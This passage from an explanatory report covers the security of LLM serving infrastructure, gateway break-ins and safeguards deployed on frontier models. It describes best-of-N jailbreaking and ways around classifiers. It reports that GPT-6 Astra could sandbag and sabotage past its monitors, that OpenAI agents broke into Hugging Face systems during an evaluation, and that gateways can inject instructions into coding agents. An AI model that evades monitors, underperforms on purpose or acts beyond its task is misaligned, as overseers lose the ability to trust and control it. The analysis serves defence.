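A flaw from June allowed the kind of hash collision that vLLM avoids by using SHA-256. LMCache versions up to 0.4.6 shortened each image's fingerprint to one of 65,536 values. If those values are evenly distributed, there is about a 50% chance that two of any 300 different images share a fingerprint. The engine could then answer a question about one image using cached data from another. vuln.today rates the flaw as minor because an attacker needs local access, but a collision could also happen by chance.

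The cache salt is a defence against leakage, but The Hacker News reports that before vLLM 0.30.0, a single malformed salt could crash an engine that used LMCache's multiprocess mode.

The llama.cpp flaw is in an optional server that lets several computers share the work of running one model. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports that the fix came out on 24 November, two days before the security company VulnCheck disclosed the flaw. Nobody had reported an attack at that point. It was the third critical flaw in this component in about five weeks. The project's documentation already called the component "fragile and insecure" and warned against running it on an open network.

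### The same mistake in several engines

A large model runs as several processes, often on several machines, which exchange prompts, results and cached data. Developers often assume that only their own programs can reach these internal channels, so they leave out authentication. Many also used pickle, a Python format for storing data, to encode the messages. A pickled message can contain code that runs as soon as the receiving program unpacks it, so anyone who can connect to an unauthenticated channel that uses pickle can take over the server.

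Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traced this mistake across several projects. After finding it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, Oligo found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied some of it directly. The vulnerable SGLang file began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM.

Meta and Modular switched to data formats that can't carry code. vLLM replaced the old version of its engine, and NVIDIA added a check that each message comes from someone who holds a secret key. Some projects that had copied the code were not fully fixed. When Oligo published its findings, which The Hacker News (2025) covered that November, SGLang had only partly fixed the problem, and Sarathi-Serve, the research engine that Agrawal and colleagues built to test splitting long prompts into chunks, was still vulnerable.

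The mistake kept reappearing in 2026. Orca Security found three more cases in SGLang, two of which let an outsider run code without a login if the operator exposed certain features to a network. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes another case in LMDeploy, a separate engine, which was present from version 0.9.2 until 0.16.0. LMDeploy and LMCache both checked a message's type only after unpacking it, when any code inside had already run.

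Operators could also be exposed even when they chose the right setting. vLLM let them specify a private address for a channel that moves KV caches between machines. As the security company Miggo explains, the underlying PyTorch library used that address only for outgoing connections and accepted incoming ones from every network. PyTorch's developers considered this behavior intentional, so vLLM added a workaround.

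### Finding flaws with valid requests

Fuzzing means testing software with large numbers of automatically varied inputs. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent valid requests and varied their timing, overlap and cancellation, whereas conventional fuzzers send malformed data and look for crashes. Their program, GRIEF, monitors response times, memory use and cache events, and bases new tests on the combinations that put the serving engine under unusual strain.

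Rounding can change an answer even when there is no bug. GRIEF therefore repeats the test without random sampling and examines the first token that differs. Suppose the original token was "12" and the new one is "15". If the engine now gives "12" a probability of 0.48 and "15" a probability of 0.49, rounding is a likely explanation. If it gives "12" a probability of 0.001, something else must have changed the computation.

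The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours on each of two engines, vLLM and SGLang. They report 15 potential flaws, ten of them confirmed by the engines' developers, but their breakdown by type adds up to only 13. Seven of those 13 involved corrupted data or a failure to keep requests separate, and the developers confirmed all seven.

One of these flaws could make a request reuse outdated KV cache data from another request. The researchers had Qwen3-8B solve maths problems alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that triggered the bug. Only the triggering request corrupted the replies. Some of the corrupted replies read fluently but reached a wrong answer, and the server reported no error. Three very different trigger prompts produced identical corrupted replies, so an attacker could use the bug for sabotage but not to plant a particular claim.

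Another flaw let one vLLM client nearly stop service for everyone else without ever having more than one request in progress. Before the attack, eight other clients waited a median of 12 milliseconds for their first token. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 of their requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. Service returned to normal as soon as the attack ended.

Continuous batching can limit the delay from one expensive request only while the engine's main loop keeps running, and here the loop kept pausing. A limit on simultaneous requests wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker needed only one request.

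GRIEF took about two minutes to find a combination of valid requests that crashed an SGLang server. The server crashed some time after those requests, so its logs showed mostly normal activity just before the crash.

### Attacks on gateways

Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a company's LiteLLM gateway. The attackers probably combined two known flaws, one that let logged-in users run commands and one that let outsiders bypass the login. They copied credentials from the gateway's running process, including keys for model providers, the gateway's master key and its database login. They then used the database login to copy model settings and virtual keys, which the gateway issues to its users. They also installed software to mine cryptocurrency and created ways to regain access.

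The attackers reportedly stole credentials and computing time, which are easy to sell or use. Microsoft does not report that they took prompts or replies, though control of the gateway would probably have let them read both.

In another case, attackers broke into RAGFlow, a system that retrieves documents for language models. They changed the application so that it sent them each new provider key when someone entered it. Replacing the stolen keys would not have helped until the operator found and removed this change.

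Much of the other evidence comes from honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. Honeypots show what attackers try, but not how many real systems they get into. The reports come from companies that sell security products and so have an interest in emphasizing the danger.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on decoys that ran LiteLLM and other tools. Attackers used the same command flaw as in Microsoft's case and a login check that failed open, so that LiteLLM treated anyone whose token it couldn't validate as a user with no restrictions. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists versions before 1.84.0 as affected.

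Some attackers also searched the running program's memory for the master key, because LiteLLM doesn't keep it in a file. This required knowing how LiteLLM works internally, so at least some attack tools target gateways specifically.

Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on its decoys, including attempts to exploit a LiteLLM flaw within days of its disclosure. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes 35,000 attack sessions on decoys between December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers linked these sessions to a group that finds exposed models, checks that they work and sells access to them.

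Attackers have targeted GPUStack, which manages GPU servers, as well as LiteLLM. *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (Jack, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has added a GPUStack flaw to its list of exploited flaws. The flaw gave outsiders administrator rights in some configurations, and GPUStack 2.2.2 fixes it.

Attackers have also tampered with the software before operators installed it. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* describes two malicious LiteLLM releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that sent cloud credentials and other keys to the attackers. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* (Alum, 2026) reports a similar release in October, but it is weaker evidence because it rests on a security vendor's blog post.

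### What a scan can establish

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, September 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed to the internet, only 2% of which required HTTP authentication.

A scan like this can show that a server answers strangers and whether it asks for a login first, but not that the other 98% are open to abuse. Some may answer a first request from anyone but require a key to use the model. Others may be tests without valuable data, or decoys like those run by Wiz and Zenity. One organization may own many of the addresses. The count also doesn't measure how many servers attackers have entered, and it misses servers that the scan didn't recognize.

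Testing a specific weakness gives stronger evidence. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that Wiz found nearly one in ten public LiteLLM gateways still accepted the default key. Anyone who knows that key can use one of these gateways, whatever other protections the operator has installed.

### Accidents without an attacker

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. In its report on the outage, OpenAI blamed a bug in an open-source library that connected its servers to a cache of user information (not a KV cache).

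Requests from different users reused the same connections to the cache. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in the connection, and the next request could receive it. A change to OpenAI's servers had caused a surge in cancellations, which made this much more likely. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The details included names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

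OpenAI fixed the bug and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. GIFT, the monitor that Shi and colleagues designed, applies a similar ownership check to GPU memory.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes bugs that made Claude's replies worse over several weeks. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. The router tended to keep sending a user's later messages to the same kind of server, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

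The second bug was a configuration error that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third was a fault in a compiler, the software that translates the model's operations into instructions for the chip. The fault sometimes made the server leave out the most likely next token.

Anthropic's quality tests missed much of the damage, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. The overlapping bugs also produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made user complaints hard to interpret. Customers had received the model they paid for, so a statistical test that flagged these replies would have detected a real fault but not a substituted model.

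### Controls on a compromised machine

Anyone who takes over the machine running a gateway can tamper with its filters, rate limits and logs, just as they could with monitors inside an engine. Someone who steals a provider key doesn't need that control, because they can send requests straight to the model provider, bypassing the gateway's filters and budgets. The provider's own monitors still apply, but the traffic appears to come from the key's owner, so an automatic cut-off could hit the victim of the theft.

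Separation between tenants can fail in the same way. For example, an intruder who copies the secret used to generate KVGov's salts could compute the salts and use them to test for other tenants' cached text.

A break-in can also spread to the gateway's users. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* showed that a compromised gateway could add tool-use instructions to its replies to agents such as Claude Code, which can run commands on a user's computer.

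Ordinary security measures would have prevented or limited most of these cases. Patching quickly matters because attackers start using new flaws within days, but it couldn't help LMCache's users before a fix existed. Operators who installed every new release immediately would have installed the malicious versions of LiteLLM. They can reduce that risk by verifying where a release came from and testing it first on a machine without real credentials.

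Authentication has to work in practice, not just be turned on in the settings. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) describes two flaws in LiteLLM versions before 1.83.9 that let any account holder gain administrative access. Check Point, the security company that reported the flaws, recommends testing whether limited roles actually restrict what users can do.

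Network separation keeps outsiders away from internal channels such as those in LMCache and llama.cpp, but it doesn't protect against a paying tenant whose valid requests trigger a bug, as in the fuzzing study. An operator with especially sensitive customers may therefore have to give them separate servers.

Least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs, limits the damage once an attacker is inside. Microsoft recommends storing provider keys in a dedicated secret store, restricting the gateway's database permissions and giving each team its own key with a spending limit. It also recommends blocking outgoing connections except to the services the gateway needs. This last rule could have stopped the attackers in the LiteLLM break-in from sending stolen credentials to their own servers, even after they had taken over the gateway.

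## Deployed controls as their operators describe them

Most of what the public knows about controls in commercial services comes from the companies that run them. Customers can count how often a service refuses a request or switches models, but not how many harmful requests got through.

### Classifiers and fallback on the Fable models

Anthropic offers its most capable model to approved partners as Claude Mythos and to anyone as Claude Fable, which has additional safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request to Fable and everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. A hostile website might therefore be able to push a user's conversation onto a weaker model, much as added strings can steer a router.

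What happens to a flagged request depends on its subject:

| Subject of the request | Result in Anthropic's apps | Charge if the block comes before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.8 answers | No |
| Biology and chemistry research | Claude Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Development of frontier language models | Claude Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | No answer | Yes |

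When the apps switch models, they show a notice and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Opus has its own safety checks and may block the request too.

API customers have to set up fallback to a second model themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that without it, a refused request returns a successful response marked as a refusal. A program that checks only for error codes could mistake this for an answer. Fallback fails closed, so the customer still gets the refusal if the second model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit.

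The price of a blocked request depends on its subject and on when the block occurs. Suppose a customer sends Fable 5.1 a prompt of 20,000 uncached tokens, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If a classifier blocks the prompt before any output, the customer pays nothing for a cybersecurity request and 20 cents for a biology request. If the block comes after 1,000 tokens of output, the customer pays 25 cents in either case, and the fallback model's answer costs extra.

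Anthropic charges for early refusals only in categories where it measures few false positives, and says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. An attacker who sent 500 versions of the biology prompt would pay $100, which wouldn't deter a well-funded group. Honest customers also pay the charge when the classifier wrongly flags their requests.

### How often Fable falls back

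When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. This figure isn't comparable with the refusal rates of its earlier classifiers, which were shares of traffic, because a session can contain many requests. If each request independently had a 0.1% chance of triggering a fallback, 4.9% of 50-request sessions would contain at least one.

The average also hides large differences between users. CovertSwarm's *Claude Fable 5*, a blog post by a security company, objects that for people who do security work, "that 5% is the job". Suppose 3% of sessions involve security work and 80% of those trigger a fallback, compared with 1% of all other sessions. The overall rate would be only 3.4%, but the model would be nearly useless to security staff.

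Many of these false positives are deliberate. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, high-risk work such as penetration testing, low-risk work such as scanning public systems, and harmless work such as debugging. It aims to block the first two. It also blocks much of the low-risk group and some harmless requests, as a safety margin against dangerous requests that look innocent. At launch, a company manager told Axios that the settings were "deliberately more conservative" (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*).

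Anthropic has since changed the safeguards several times, beginning early on with one for requests about developing frontier language models. Fable at first gave weaker help with some of these requests without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal state. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible after researchers protested.

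The company explained, in a statement Willison also quotes, that users can test a visible safeguard for gaps, so making one robust takes longer. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause fewer false positives, but customers can't tell a deliberate restriction from a poor answer. Testing the model's identity wouldn't help them tell, because they did get Fable, only in a weakened form.

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the concern was Fable's ability to write proofs of concept, which demonstrate a flaw and often help security teams fix it. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99%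 of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, argues in *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this trade-off hurts defenders rather than attackers, because defenders lose the best model for everyday work while attackers can turn to open-weight and foreign models. Anthropic's own tests support part of her argument. Every other model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, so blocking that behaviour in Fable denied attackers little.

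Anthropic justifies the margin by arguing that a narrow boundary makes a jailbreak more likely to reach requests where Fable could find flaws that no widely available model can. In support, the company reports that outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of a reward programme. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing period.

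Later changes brought the safeguards closer to what critics wanted. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing, mostly for health and educational questions. Professional research in fields such as virology and drug design still went to Opus. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that, with Fable 5.1 at the end of August, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that drop came from a rule change that let Fable look for software vulnerabilities, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

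### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

Fable's classifiers mainly target people who misuse a model. OpenAI also monitors its models for harmful actions that no user asked for. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated as critical in cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company monitors every external use of Astra that involves tools, such as running programs or browsing the web. It describes the computing power required as significant but gives no figure.

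The monitor is a set of classifiers that check the model's actions and its chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do. If an action looks unauthorized, the monitor can pause or stop the task. Users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may then be asked to review the action and continue. On the API, the monitor ends the task.

False alarms are a particular problem for long tasks. If the monitor wrongly flagged one action in 10,000, it would interrupt 9.5% of harmless tasks with 1,000 actions each. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

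OpenAI also acknowledges that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors. When researchers instructed the model to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. It has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. These results cover what the model can do when told to, and don't measure how often it tries to hide anything in normal use.

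In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better alignment, but if a monitor relies partly on the chain of thought, a model whose chain of thought reveals less could also receive fewer flags without behaving better.

Tests that record actions avoid this problem. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra extremely difficult hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to reach these targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is stronger evidence of a change in behaviour, although a model might act differently if it recognized the test.

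### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on hacking tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was running for customers at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. This implies that those safeguards were not blocking the agents during the evaluation.

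A retrospective test can show whether a safeguard flags the actions that agents took. If the safeguard reliably flags an early, necessary step, that is good evidence that it would have stopped the same sequence of actions. The test can't show what the agents would have done after being blocked. They might have tried another route, but the recording wouldn't show this because the safeguard wasn't in place when it was made.

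This uncertainty matters more when there are many attempts. If a safeguard stops each attempt with 99% probability and the attempts are independent, it has about a 37% chance of stopping all of 100 attempts. OpenAI's announcement gives no detection rate and doesn't describe how the company ran the test.

The judgement may also be true simply because safeguards against misuse would have stopped the evaluation itself. The task in ExploitGym is to develop exploits, which these safeguards are supposed to block. An operator measuring dangerous abilities therefore needs other protection, such as strict isolation and monitoring for actions outside the task. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation, network controls and monitoring.

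### Rate limits

Operators use classifiers to assess what a request contains and rate limits to restrict how much an account can do. They commonly set separate limits on requests, tokens and spending.

| Limit | What it restrains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Repeated attempts, such as many versions of one jailbreak | A few very large requests |
| Tokens per minute | Use of computing time and the amount of text an account can extract | Many small requests |
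| Spending per month | Losses from a stolen key or a faulty program | Harm that costs little |

A limit of 50 requests per minute lets an attacker send 500 versions of a jailbreak in ten minutes. With 25 accounts, the same attack takes 24 seconds. At Fable 5.1's price, a spending limit of $1,000 would allow 20 million output tokens, or somewhat fewer after paying for the prompts. These limits make abuse slower and more expensive, but they do not detect it. Some attacks fit easily within ordinary limits, as the test for a cached document did. Preventing an attacker from filling the cache memory requires a separate quota.

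Anthropic counts refused requests against the rate limit, including those it doesn't charge for. Without this rule, an attacker could test the cybersecurity classifier for free as often as they liked. A request that falls back to another model counts against both models' limits. A company whose work often triggers the classifiers therefore needs a high enough limit on the fallback model, or its users will get refusals at busy times.

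### Why an account is a poor stand-in for a person

Rate limits and suspensions apply to accounts, but one person can have many accounts. Anthropic reports that companies trying to copy a model's abilities by training on its answers, a practice called distillation, often use thousands of fake accounts. If 5,000 accounts each collected a million tokens a day, they would collect five billion in total, although each might look like an ordinary customer's. Closing one would reduce the total by 0.02%.

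Many people can also share one account, as a reseller's customers do. If one of them breaks the rules, suspending the account cuts off all the others. The person using an account may not be its owner. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the recent misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers.

The export controls of June 2026 showed how little an operator can learn about a user from an account. The order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

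Operators can restrict an account without closing it. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. An honest customer flagged by mistake then loses some answers rather than all access. By contrast, Anthropic relaxes some safeguards for security professionals and life scientists who pass a check. This helps legitimate experts, but it also makes their accounts more valuable to thieves.

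In their announcements of these controls, the companies don't report how many accounts they have suspended or how many suspensions they reversed on appeal, so readers can't tell how often the companies suspend the right person's account.

### The case for keeping prompts

Connecting several accounts to one attacker requires a record of what those accounts did. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept all prompts and replies for 30 days on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different prompts, hoping that one will work.

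If each version of a prompt has a 0.2% chance of success, an attacker who tries 500 versions has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the operator notices the similarity and closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 3.9%. But an attacker with 25 accounts can make 20 attempts from each and restore the 63% chance, unless the operator compares prompts across accounts. Keeping only a hash of each prompt wouldn't help much with that comparison, because a small change to a prompt produces a completely different hash.

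Anthropic says it does not train models on this data. By default no employee can read it, but a small group of approved reviewers can look at conversations that automated systems have flagged. Each access is recorded in a log that reviewers can't alter. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires otherwise.

The example supports keeping prompts for a while, but not necessarily for 30 days. Detecting 500 attempts within ten minutes would require only a short record. Longer storage helps against slow campaigns, such as espionage spread over weeks. In its explanations of the policy, Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks it detected only because it had kept data for 30 days.

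### The case for discarding them

A service can't leak prompts it no longer has. An intruder who has access to a server's data for a week before anyone notices could read up to 37 days of prompts if the operator keeps them for 30 days, but only that week's new prompts if the operator keeps none. Discarding data also keeps it from curious employees and later legal demands.

Apple runs the larger models behind its AI features on Private Cloud Compute, a stateless system that keeps nothing from a request once it has answered. According to *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, a German news report, Apple's software chief Craig Federighi said that Apple can't access requests and uses them only to carry out the user's command. He also said that outside researchers can continually check the design. Such checks make the promise more credible than a written policy, since customers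 usually can't verify that a company has deleted its copies.

But more companies are now involved. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini model. *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that some of Apple's AI features also run on Google's servers, and that Apple now shows users a notice about this. Outside checks would need to cover those servers too.

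A stateless service can still run a classifier on each request, but it cannot compare a request with earlier ones, and it keeps no evidence for investigating an incident or deciding an appeal. These limits probably matter less for a phone assistant than for a model that can carry out cyberattacks.

### Monitoring without reading the prompts

Banks, law firms and hospitals often can't let a supplier store their data, so OpenAI and Anthropic have developed compromises. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that Anthropic followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which had reached public testing by late November.

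| Design | Where prompts stay after the reply | Who learns of a suspicious pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for Fable | With Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Anthropic |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses | The customer |
| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or at OpenAI under the customer's encryption key | The customer in full; OpenAI learns only the type and severity |
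| Private Cloud Compute | Nowhere | Nobody, because there are no earlier requests to compare |

Both compromises let automated systems look for patterns across requests without showing the text to the provider's staff. OpenAI can use its limited signal to decide whether to restrict the customer, while Anthropic sends the flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic's approach should work well against a stolen key or a dishonest employee, but less well if the customer itself is the attacker. Anthropic's *Covered Models* notes that the real-time classifiers and the company's enforcement systems still apply to customers with a temporary exemption from data retention.

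Outsiders have little evidence of how well either system works. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could check the company's central claim until it published the technical details, which it planned to do in September. OpenAI also makes an exception to zero retention for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review and reporting.

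The certifying hardware that Cai and colleagues recommend for checking a model's identity could also make these claims easier to check. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a survey that this hardware can already support confidential inference at large scale. Computing directly on encrypted prompts, which would remove the need to trust the hardware, remains a long-term goal. Tetali, who works on privacy at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that the same technology can support strong safety checks without routine human access, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties.

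### Models that run without these controls

All these controls work only if the operator chooses to run them. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can serve it without classifiers, rate limits, account checks or logs. Refusals trained into the weights come with the download, but users can weaken them by training the model further. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do the same.

How much this undermines the controls depends on how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, argues that good supporting software can close much of the gap. He cites a Prague company that reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable cybersecurity results with a much smaller and cheaper model. Blocking a task in Fable mainly inconveniences honest users if a freely available model can do the same task with such software. The classifiers keep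 Fable's other abilities from most attackers until freely available models catch up. Distillation helps them catch up sooner, which is one reason Anthropic tries to prevent it.
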